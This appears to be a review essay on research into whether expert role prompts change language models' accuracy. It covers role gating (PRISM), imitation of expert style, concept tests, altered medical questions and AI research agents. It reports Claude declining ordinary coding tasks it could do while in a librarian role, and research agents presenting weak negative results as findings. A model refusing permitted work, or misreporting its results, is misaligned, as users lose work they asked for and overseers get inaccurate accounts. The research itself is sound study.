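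Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories. A model grader, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers report that long expert roles raised the score by 0.65 for extraction (pulling requested information out of a text) and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. They attribute the gains to better structure and closer attention to the requested format, and say that the science role added no new facts.

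In one of their examples, Mistral-7B had to find the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. With no role, it correctly counted one outcome out of 36 that totals less than 3, a pair of ones, and answered 35/36. With a math role, it counted nine such outcomes, and the grader's score fell from 9 to 1.5. Both longer versions of the math role included an instruction to double-check calculations, which evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will do so.

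A role had a more useful effect on refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused 53.2% of the harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test when given no role and 70.9% when given a long safety monitor role. One would expect this if a role is an instruction about behavior, since post-training had taught the model how to refuse and the role made it do so more often.

R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B are reasoning-distilled models, trained on worked solutions from a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They did better on MT-Bench's reasoning, coding and science questions with almost any role than with none, whether or not the role matched the subject. R1-Qwen-7B scored 5.10 on coding with no role, 6.55 with the matched role and 6.33 on average across all twelve roles. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured text at the start encourages these models to reason more. If so, a long prompt that doesn't mention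 an expert might bring the same benefit.

### Training a model to leave the role out

If a role helps with some requests and hurts with others, the obvious remedy is to use it only where it helps. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that learns when to use a role. It needs only the names of some fields and a template for writing role descriptions, without outside answers or human labels.

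The model first writes questions suited to each role. It answers every question once with the role and once without. Then it compares the two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. The role wins only if the model picks the answer written with the role both times.

Hu and colleagues adopted this strict rule after a simpler method failed. When Mistral-7B scored each answer separately, it scored the math role's answer higher 68 times out of 100. But the independent grader's MT-Bench math score for Mistral fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that role. The researchers attribute the mismatch to Mistral favoring longer answers, even incorrect ones.

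The method uses the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system can switch on or off. The adapter learns to produce the kind of answer the role produced, without the role in the prompt. A second component, called the gate, learns to predict from the question whether the role would win. For each new question, the gate switches the adapter on if it predicts at least a 50% chance of a win. Otherwise, the original model answers.

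PRISM raised Qwen2.5-7B from 71.8 to 73.5 out of 100 on an overall score that combined writing, knowledge and safety tests. The same model scored 72.2 with a matched role for every task. PRISM also raised Llama-3.1-8B from 67.5 to 70.3 and Mistral-7B from 79.9 to 81.5, and it left the MMLU accuracy of all three models unchanged.

At least for Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU scores stayed the same mostly because PRISM's gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the safety requests. For the reasoning-distilled models, the gate left the adapter off for more than 97% of all requests, and the overall gains were less than one point.

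PRISM's partial success is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' failure to predict the best role, because they were choosing among 162 roles for questions of one type, while PRISM mostly has to distinguish between types of request, such as a factual quiz and an email to draft. After training on 600 examples for Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM's gate made the right choice 68.8% of the time, compared with 53% for always leaving the role out.

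### Whether following a role competes with recall

Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the losses occur because a role puts the model into the instruction-following mode it learned in post-training, which interferes with recalling facts from pre-training. If so, a role would help with tasks that depend on style and format but hurt performance on those that depend on stored knowledge.

Some of the results fit this well. On MMLU, the long description lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy more than the short label did. The models that responded more strongly to roles in the safety tests also lost more accuracy on MMLU. With matched roles, the average refusal rate rose by 1.9 points for Mistral-7B, 7.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, while MMLU accuracy fell by 1.4, 2.7 and 22.1 points respectively. This is the predicted order, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

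However, the explanation is still a conjecture. Hu and colleagues didn't measure any competition inside the models, and several of their results suggest another cause.

The drop for Llama-3.1-8B is the hardest to explain by weaker recall. With the role, its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, though even a model with no knowledge would get about 25% by guessing among four options. The researchers used the role of a helpful assistant for these questions and for a group of miscellaneous subjects, where accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. It is hard to see why this role would erase the model's knowledge of economics but spare most of its knowledge of other subjects.

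A problem with the scoring seems more likely. As in Salewski and colleagues' test, the researchers counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer to each MMLU question, instead of having the model write one out. If a role makes the model more likely to begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", all four letters become improbable as the first word, and the highest-ranked one may be a poor guide to what the model would have answered.

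Zheng and colleagues' results add to this doubt. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions, and none of their 162 short roles had a significant effect on its accuracy. Hu and colleagues found a loss of 3.6 points with a five-token label, and a loss that large should have shown up in Zheng and colleagues' tests too. The two teams used different prompts and roles, and Hu and colleagues put five solved examples before each question. Whatever caused the difference, a short role doesn't reliably damage this model's recall.

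Even where the loss is real, the role may not cause all of it. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.4 points when the researchers emptied its default system prompt without adding a role, so part of its drop with a role could come from losing that prompt. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that describing the person who asks a question, without giving the model a role, can also change accuracy a great deal. On a set of biomedical research questions, descriptions unrelated to the topic reduced models' accuracy by up to 55% relative to baseline, while relevant descriptions helped almost all the models. Researchers could separate the effect of following a role from that of reading extra text by comparing a role with a neutral passage of the same length.

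PRISM's adapter imitates role answers without a role in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues left it on for every question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell to 67.4%, about as large a drop as with a role in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed at 68.4%, although a role in the prompt had lowered it by 22 points. The expert manner alone might therefore explain Qwen's loss, but for Llama the text of the prompt seems to matter far more.

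The results also don't divide as neatly into knowledge tasks and style tasks as the theory requires. Hu and colleagues count reasoning without examples among the abilities that a role damages, but Qwen2.5-7B's score in MT-Bench's reasoning category rose by 0.40, which they attribute to better formatting. The error about the dice, however, was a mistake in counting rather than a failure to recall a fact. For Mistral-7B, matched roles lowered the score in all eight categories, including writing and roleplay, where a role should help most.

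The MT-Bench results are weak evidence because each category has only ten questions. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the margins of error were 0.58 and 1.0, so the drop could easily be chance. The researchers also report the gain in extraction as 0.65 in the text but 0.20 in the results table, for what seems to be the same model. A few changes are more convincing, such as Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 1.65 points in extraction and Mistral-7B's loss of almost 3 points in math.

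### Newer and larger models

A defender of expert prompts can reply that all this evidence comes from small models. Current commercial models are much larger and often reason at length before they answer, so they might adopt a role's tone and still get their facts right. Hu and colleagues' MMLU test couldn't show this even for their reasoning-distilled models, because it read off an answer letter before the models could reason.

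Model size alone doesn't seem to explain how roles affect accuracy, since Zheng and colleagues found that sensitivity to roles didn't change consistently with the number of parameters. None of the roles affected Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy, but more roles lowered accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 than for the 8-billion one.

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, tested two much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave the models twelve programming tasks and ran each task five times with no role and with each of three roles. The roles were biographies several paragraphs long, of a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian. Automated tests then checked the code. The average percentage of tests passed was:

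| Role | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 96.8 |
| Thorough engineer | 86.9 | 95.7 |
| Minimalist engineer | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Research librarian | 67.1 | 94.5 |

No role raised either model's score, but the roles did change the manner of the answers. In the minimalist engineer role, Claude's answers were 30% shorter and GPT-5.5's 25% shorter. The biography mentioned that this engineer's code tends to be short, so the models may have treated that as a style instruction.

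The librarian role produced the clearest loss. In 55 of its 60 answers, Claude said it was a librarian or otherwise not a programmer, and 12 of the 60 contained no code. If those 12 scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 84%. The loss had little to do with recall, since Claude could do most of the tasks but sometimes declined to in this role. GPT-5.5 never refused or added such a disclaimer, though one of its answers hit the length limit and was empty.

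A user who wants code is unlikely to ask for a librarian, so the engineer roles are the more relevant test. With them, Claude scored 2.5 and 5.3 points lower, and GPT-5.5 scored about one point lower in each case. With only twelve tasks, these drops are weak evidence of a general loss. The baselines of 92% and 97% also left little room for improvement, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment could detect harm much more easily than a benefit. Harder tasks would be a fairer test of whether an expert role helps.

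## The case that models imitate expert writing with or without a role

Someone who asks a chatbot about a heart murmur without giving it a role will usually still get clinical terms, a tidy structure and advice to see a doctor. On the most radical view of expert prompts, this is because the model has learned how expert text reads and imitates it with or without a role. A role may change which kind of expert the model imitates.

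If models imitate expert writing with or without a role, researchers can't detect the imitation by comparing answers given with and without one. This view predicts that roles should hardly affect accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues found roughly that when they tested 162 roles. But a model that already used everything it knew, even without a role, would give the same result. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need questions on which the familiar wording leads to a wrong answer.

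### Speaking a field's language

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the end of the 1990s he could take part competently in their technical arguments without being a physicist. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability interactional expertise. People who also do a field's practical work have contributory expertise.

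Collins and Evans argue that a person who has spent long enough in a field's conversations can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They even conjecture that such a person could in principle be impossible to tell from a practitioner in a test that uses only language, though they admit that this may be wrong. So a model that could talk like a physicist in their sense would make good technical judgements as well as sound right, even if it couldn't contribute to physics.

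One of Collins's arguments shows how demanding the standard is. In 2000, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project told him that its 4-kilometer detectors only had to match the noise level of a 40-meter prototype, because the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power-recycling, a configuration the larger detectors would need to get enough light. It hadn't, and the director agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he called it technical rather than fundamental. To ask that question, Collins had to notice what was missing from the director's argument, which he couldn't have done with a good vocabulary alone.

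So the strongest version of the radical view has to deny that models have even interactional expertise. Collins (2024) makes roughly this case in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. Scientists learn a field in small groups whose members trust each other and know which papers to ignore, whereas a model learns from the internet, where careful researchers and cranks both write fluently. The model can learn grammar and tone from nearly every writer in its training text, but the writers contradict each other about the facts, and counting their opinions doesn't reveal who is right.

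Collins was writing about models of the GPT-4 generation. He discusses human feedback, which he regards as an attempt to socialize a model after its initial training, but he doesn't discuss reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That method gives a model a signal about whether its answers are correct that doesn't depend on what most people have written. His argument is therefore weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, than for a field such as law.

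### Expert form around wrong content

A 2023 experiment shows how easily models can copy style without gaining knowledge. At the time, several teams were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to get a cheap equivalent. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues did this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using mostly conversations people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

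On benchmarks of knowledge and programming, however, the copies did no better than the models the researchers started from, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the copy both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong.

The experiment poses a problem for the view that models only imitate, although people who hold that view often take it as support. ChatGPT and its copies wrote in much the same style, but ChatGPT had far more knowledge, so it must have had more than the style. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap to the knowledge and abilities ChatGPT acquired from its much larger pre-training.

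Imitation could also improve accuracy when the training examples were similar enough to the test. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers about the kind of facts one benchmark tests. A model trained on these improved sharply on that benchmark and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. It had either learned new facts from the examples or learned to use facts it already had.

A much newer model can also present bad content in the style of an expert. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a customized version of GPT-5.1 ten papers from viXra, a repository of fringe science, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. One question was whether a closed mathematical expression exists for the fine structure constant, a number in atomic and quantum physics that physicists can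 measure but not derive. Ordinary GPT-5.1 answered that there is no valid one, and two experts scored its answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The customized version fluently offered several, and both experts gave it 0.

This is good evidence that fluency is a poor guide to whether an answer is true, but weak evidence about GPT-5.1's ability, because the customized version was following instructions and the ordinary version gave the accepted answer. Collins and colleagues themselves expect models to get most technical questions roughly right, since most of what people write about them online reflects mainstream science.

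They also tried an informal test that comes closer to the radical view. They asked a group of models to write a journal paper about LIGO's detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. No such detection is possible, because neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses and a system with a black hole that heavy would produce a signal too low in frequency for LIGO to identify. Only one or two of the models noticed the error in the neutron star's mass, and none noticed the frequency problem.

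A physicist would have objected before writing the paper. But Collins and colleagues don't name the models or say how many there were, and the prompt asked them to write a paper, not to check whether the detection was possible. A model that wrote the paper might have found both errors if asked that question directly. It would then have had the knowledge and failed to use it, which is still a kind of failure because a person who needs an expert often doesn't know which question to ask.

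### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam may reveal much less about a model than about a person. A teacher can learn a lot from a few exam questions because people's misunderstandings tend to be consistent. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake.

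They set this out formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept assigns 1 to every piece of text that counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other relevant piece. Call the correct interpretation *f*\* and the set of interpretations that people actually hold F_h. A keystone is a minimal set of test items, S, such that for every *f* in F_h:

if *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f*\*

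No person who misunderstands the concept gets the whole set right. But this is guaranteed only for interpretations in F_h. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only facades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They also misjudged whether something was an example in about 28% of cases. The paper reports this rate as 55% because it doubles the raw figure, so that pure guessing would count as a 100% failure rate.

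In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person doing all three. To see how common such contradictions are, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which one it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. Because the rates differ so much, incoherence looks more like a fault of particular models than a consequence of learning language by prediction.

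Their automated version of the test is harder to interpret. A model writes a new question about a concept, answers it and later marks its own answer, and the researchers count disagreements as misunderstandings. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but failed to agree with this answer when marking it. A single marking error like this is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept it has already applied correctly.

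Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these errors. That is convincing for rhyme, but less so for constructing a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy. Plenty of economics students might recite the definition and still fail that task. Similarly, the physics novice in Chi and colleagues' study could list the features of an inclined plane without knowing what to do with them. The failure rates are from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they shouldn't be read as current.

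### Taking away the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was now the right choice, 68 questions remained. Six models answered both versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

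A model that reasons its way to a treatment and doesn't find it on the list should choose "none", while a model that matches the case to a familiar option may choose the most familiar one left. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table disagree on how much each lost.

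Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, which seems right. Whether the models were matching patterns is less certain, because the altered version is also a harder question. On the original, a solver only has to find the right option more plausible than the others. On the altered one, the solver has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. Suppose three wrong options remain and a solver correctly rejects each of them 95% of the time, independently. The chance of rejecting all three is:

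0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

That is close to DeepSeek-R1's score, so its drop is about what one might expect from a good reasoner with imperfect knowledge. To score Llama's 43%, a solver would have to reject each wrong option only about 75% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with getting 81% of the original questions right by reasoning. The test therefore gives fairly strong evidence that Llama is pattern matching, but very little that DeepSeek-R1 is.

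A defender of the models can also argue that people fail altered questions. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists got the mammography question wrong at first, and nobody concludes that they were only imitating doctors. Bedi and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their study can't show whether doctors would have lost 9 points, 38 points or none.

*Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compared people and models on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant can double her chance of winning by switching. The puzzle is so well known that it is easy to recite the usual answer even when a change to the puzzle makes it wrong. If the host hasn't opened a door, for example, switching gains nothing. Collins and Thorne gave a new variation to a panel of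 people and a panel of models, and the responses were "starkly different". At least on this puzzle, that counts against the reply that people and models go wrong in the same way.

Their explanation of progress is less satisfactory. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an earlier variation called the "Dumb Monty Hall problem", and about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne argue that this was because people had written about the variation in the meantime, or developers had patched it by hand, and not because the models had got better at reasoning. They expect the same to happen with their new variation. This may well be true of a famous trick question, but if every failure is explained as a lack of reasoning and every later success as new text, no result could count against the explanation. One could test it by giving new models variations that nobody has published and seeing whether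 they still fail at the old rate.

### Revising a judgement

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess reasoning under uncertainty. These tests add information to a case in stages, as doctors usually receive it, whereas a typical exam question presents the whole case at once. A question might describe a patient with chest pain, suggest a blood clot in the lung, and then add that the patient has just taken a long flight. The test-taker rates how much the new fact changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

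Often there is no single right rating, so a panel of experienced clinicians sets the standard, and answers that fewer panelists chose earn partial credit. If ten panelists chose +1 and five chose +2, a scoring scheme could give full credit for +1 and half credit for +2. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes 750 such questions that McCoy and colleagues assembled in 2025 from ten international datasets, in specialties from surgery to psychiatry. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency-room cases that uses the same method, reports that the models in McCoy and colleagues' study consistently did worse than expert clinicians.

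This tests reasoning better than asking for a definition, because the model has to work out what a new fact implies for a particular patient. The result also fits Collins's argument. If clinicians learn by working together how far to shift their suspicions, and seldom write it down, a model trained on text has little to imitate.

However, the scoring rewards agreement with experts, and a whole panel of experts can be wrong. A panel of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists, before their training, would have marked down a correct answer about mammograms. So a low score shows that a model doesn't revise its judgements as clinicians do, but showing that the clinicians' revisions were better takes further evidence, such as what the patients actually had. A high score wouldn't distinguish expertise from imitation either, since a very good imitator of clinicians should get one.

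### Results that nobody had written down

The best reply to the imitation view is work that a model couldn't have copied because it didn't exist yet. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system, uses language models to propose programs and an automatic test to choose among them. Its developers report improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. In 2026, Prime Intellect reported that AI agents (models that plan and use tools over many steps) had beaten its human baseline at making a small language model train faster.

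Proponents of the imitation view can reply that the models only produced variations on familiar code and that the automatic test identified the good ones. This is partly fair. But if imitation plus a test can improve on the best human result, we learn little about what the model can't do by calling it imitation. The view is more interesting for work that no automatic test can score.

Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They scored one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

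The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing servers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they gave up on the promising ones after small tests, often on hand-picked or synthetic data, and then presented weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

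The agents could also send drafts to a copy of the model with instructions to review them like a qualified referee, which amounts to an expert prompt. The copy raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, but listed them alongside minor ones and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, called the result "dense and heavily hedged". The caveats made the text more cautious without correcting what was wrong, as in the constructed example of the disease test.

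These results support the imitation view less than the two rejections suggest. If a model had mainly learned the form of expert writing, its write-up should have been the best part of the work and its engineering the worst, but the opposite happened. The reviewers found the prose hard to follow, both papers ran over the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, whereas the human authors' version had 15. The agents lacked a sense of which evidence would settle the question and when to start again. Collins would say that scientists learn this from one another, and on this evidence he may be right.

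The evidence is thin, though. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues didn't give a fresh team of people the same six days, and the original authors had spent months. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so the failure isn't limited to one model.

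### Adding a role to these tests

Bedi et al. and Mancoridis et al. tested models with only one way of prompting, so their results don't show whether a role would have helped. Running the same tests with and without a role could answer that question, and the three views of expert prompts predict different results.

Llama scored 81% on the original medical questions and 43% on the altered ones. If giving it a doctor's role draws out reasoning it would otherwise leave unused, the 43% should rise, perhaps by a lot. If the role changes only the manner of the answer, both scores should stay about the same, or fall slightly if following the role interferes with answering. If models imitate expert writing with or without a role, the scores should also change little, and the gap between them should remain whatever the role. A role that closed most of the gap would be hard to explain on that view.

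The test would have to be much larger than Bedi and colleagues'. With 68 questions, a rise from 43% to 50% is only five more correct answers, which could easily be luck. On Mancoridis and colleagues' concepts, researchers should look for a gain in producing and editing examples, because the models already got 94% of the definitions right, leaving little room for a role to improve them. A gain on a script concordance test wouldn't settle the matter, because a role might bring a model's ratings closer to the panel's simply by making it imitate clinicians more closely. Kirgis and colleagues' test is the closest to what people want from an expert, but each trial takes days of a specialist's time, and detecting an effect as small as most studies of roles have found would take a great many trials.

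## Whether a matching role beats a mismatched one or none

If a role draws out expertise, a matched role should beat both a mismatched role and no role. On a question about heart valves, a model told to act as a valve specialist should do at least as well as one told to act as a general cardiologist. Adding irrelevant details to the role, such as a name or a favorite color, should not affect how well the model does.

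If a role changes only the manner of an answer, or if models imitate expert writing anyway, there is no reason to expect a matching role to beat a mismatched one or none. On either view, a medical title, a legal title and a remark about colors are just extra text, and any of them might shift accuracy a little in either direction. So the test can count for or against the idea that roles draw out knowledge, but it can't distinguish between the other two views.

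### Specialties, names and favorite colors

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions on nine open models released in 2024, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions with checkable answers, in areas such as law, physics, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. Each task had a handwritten expert role, such as "You are an expert in biology". One of the models also wrote three roles for each question that fit its topic increasingly closely, such as an expert in history, ancient history and Minoan civilization. The irrelevant roles gave the model one of twelve names or one of six favorite colors.

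The researchers scored each role by its Advantage on a task:

Advantage = accuracy with the role − accuracy with no role

A matched role passed if its Advantage was positive or too small to be statistically significant, so a role with no effect would also pass. Matched roles passed on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose this criterion because they think a good model should be competent by default, so an expert role only has to do no harm.

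Improvement was much rarer. In the best result, roles of medium specialization significantly raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on 10 of the 27 tasks (37%). The most specialized roles lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on six tasks and raised it on three.

For the names and colors, the researchers looked at the worst case:

Robustness = the lowest Advantage among the irrelevant roles

The worst name or color significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, though it should have had about zero effect. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. The highest share of tasks affected, 59%, came from Llama-3.1-70B with the colors and from Llama-3.1-8B with the names, so using a larger model did not prevent the drops.

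Picking the worst of several scores exaggerates the harm, just as picking the best role after the fact exaggerates the benefit of roles. If names had no effect, but each of the twelve had an independent 2.5% chance of producing a significant drop by luck, at least one would do so on about 26% of tasks (1 − 0.975¹²). Luck could therefore explain the lower figures but not the 59%. The researchers' regression, which averaged over the names and colors, still showed a significant loss. A few of the largest drops may also be scoring errors, but that is a guess.

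These losses complicate the comparison between an expert role and no role. If almost any sentence about the model's identity lowers accuracy somewhat, an expert role that scores the same as no role may have had a small benefit that offset the loss. To find out whether the expertise matters, researchers should compare "You are an expert in math" with "Your name is Gustavo". No role is still the right comparison for a user deciding whether to write a role at all.

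Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling the models that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect their answers, or by having them answer without a role first and then revise in the role. These methods made the two largest models less sensitive to names and colors, but across all nine models they didn't improve Robustness, and they made the expert roles less useful.

### Putting experts in order

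The third measure, Fidelity, compares the order in which roles should perform with the order in which they do. It is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose a model answers 62% of a set of questions correctly as a broad expert, 66% as a focused expert and 65% as a niche expert. (These numbers are invented.) The expected order is broad, focused, niche, from worst to best. There are three pairs to check. The focused expert beats the broad one, as expected, and so does the niche expert. But the niche expert does worse than the focused one, so one pair is reversed:

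τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

A perfect match scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. With only three roles, a random order has a one in six chance of scoring 1, so the researchers resampled each model's answers 10,000 times and counted a result only if the 95% interval excluded zero.

The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so accuracies of 62.0%, 62.2% and 62.1% would also give 0.33. The original three accuracies would still give 0.33 if the model scored 75% with no role. High Fidelity therefore means that a model responds to the differences between roles, but it doesn't mean that a role is worth using.

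How specialized the expert was made no significant difference on 74% to 88% of the tasks. Matched, related and unrelated experts also performed about the same on most tasks, although the expected order (matched best, unrelated worst) was more common than the reverse. In regressions across all the models, each step up in specialization was associated with a gain of 0.8 points, and each step closer to the question's field with a gain of 0.2. A matched expert is two steps closer than an unrelated one, so its advantage is about 0.4 points. Zheng and colleagues also estimated this advantage at 0.4 points, using different roles and questions. The advantage seems real but too small for a user to notice.

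Education had a clearer effect. The largest Llama and Gemma models performed in the expected order, from worst as an uneducated person to best as someone with a graduate education, on 51% to 88% of the tasks. The smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly didn't. This is decent evidence that some models adjust the content of their answers to suit a role. But a model can produce this order just by doing worse in the uneducated roles, as models did slightly when Khan and colleagues changed their expert roles to amateur ones. In the regression, the graduate role broke the order, and the top of the scale is the part that matters for expert prompts.

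### Separating a role from a rewording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Suppose accuracy changes by two points when a user replaces "You are a helpful assistant" with "You are a supportive aide". If a cardiologist role then raises accuracy by a point and a half, the gain may have come from the change in wording rather than from the role.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured this ordinary sensitivity directly. They used 30 versions of "helpful assistant", including "handy collaborator", "dependable underling" and "competent second-in-command". Since the versions mean roughly the same thing, the researchers treated the spread of their scores as the effect of wording alone. They then gave seven models, among them GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 162 roles that differ in meaning, such as occupations,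 religions, nationalities and political figures. (Zheng and colleagues also happened to use 162 roles, but theirs was a different list.)

The scores for the 30 versions clustered around the score with no role, and the scores for the 162 roles spread much more widely. Even if all the roles were equivalent, their range would be about 30% wider, because 162 random draws from a bell curve tend to spread further than 30 do. That is far too little to explain the biggest gap, 38.6 points for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. So the meaning of a role can affect accuracy much more than wording does.

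The roles behind that gap have little to do with expertise, though. The best was "asexual person" and the worst was "person with fascism ideology". A model playing a fascist would understandably endorse falsehoods, but it is much less clear why playing an asexual person would help a model avoid popular misconceptions. That role was still in the top ten for all seven models. In scores averaged over three benchmarks, GPT-4, the strongest of the seven, had the smallest gap between its best and worst roles, at 4.6 points.

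Luz de Araujo and Roth also ranked 162 roles, along with having no role, by average accuracy across the models on MMLU, a 57-subject knowledge test. The psychologist role ranked first on the psychology questions, 20th across the social sciences and 56th over the whole test, as one would expect if a role draws out knowledge of its own field. But having no role ranked third on the psychology questions and first over the whole test.

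Expert roles did less well in the other fields. The best law role beat a prompt with no role on law questions, and the best technology role did the same on computer science questions, but in both fields the average expert ranked slightly lower than no role. None of the eleven health roles, which included a dentist and a veterinarian, did better than no role on health questions. The ranks don't show how large the differences were, and first and third place could be a fraction of a point apart. Hu and colleagues found that in their reasoning-distilled models a matched expert was only marginally better than a random one.

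### A manual for each profession

A defender of expert prompts could object that "You are a psychologist" is a weak prompt and that a serious one would describe how psychologists work. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested such detailed prompts on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model. The prompts come from a public collection of 503 profiles of scientific and engineering professions. A typical profile is about 2,500 words long. It covers the profession's principles, workflow, software, common errors and reporting standards, and ends with a checklist for deciding when the work is done.

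Kassis gave the model the same questions with five system prompts. The first was the matched profile, and the second was only that profile's opening sentence, which states the role. The third was a full profile from an unrelated profession, so the model answered questions on number theory as a cognitive neuroscientist and questions on steelmaking as an astrochemist. The fourth was a general guide to scientific rigor, about as long as a typical profile but with no reference to any field. The fifth was the baseline, "You are a helpful assistant".

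He compared the prompts on 4,488 questions from nine sets, which drew on 100 of the profiles. He scored the answers with fixed rules, so they couldn't earn credit for an expert tone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the sets and the average across all nine.

| Questions | Baseline | Role sentence | General guide | Unrelated profile | Matched profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
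| SuperGPQA (hard questions in 40 technical subfields) | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple-choice science) | 42.1 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 66.8 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| ClimaQA (climate science) | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| Average of all nine sets | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 72.1 |

The matched profile averaged 0.6 points below the baseline, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. This is more informative than most null results in this field because the interval excludes any benefit larger than 0.2 points. The matched profile also had the lowest average of the five prompts, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

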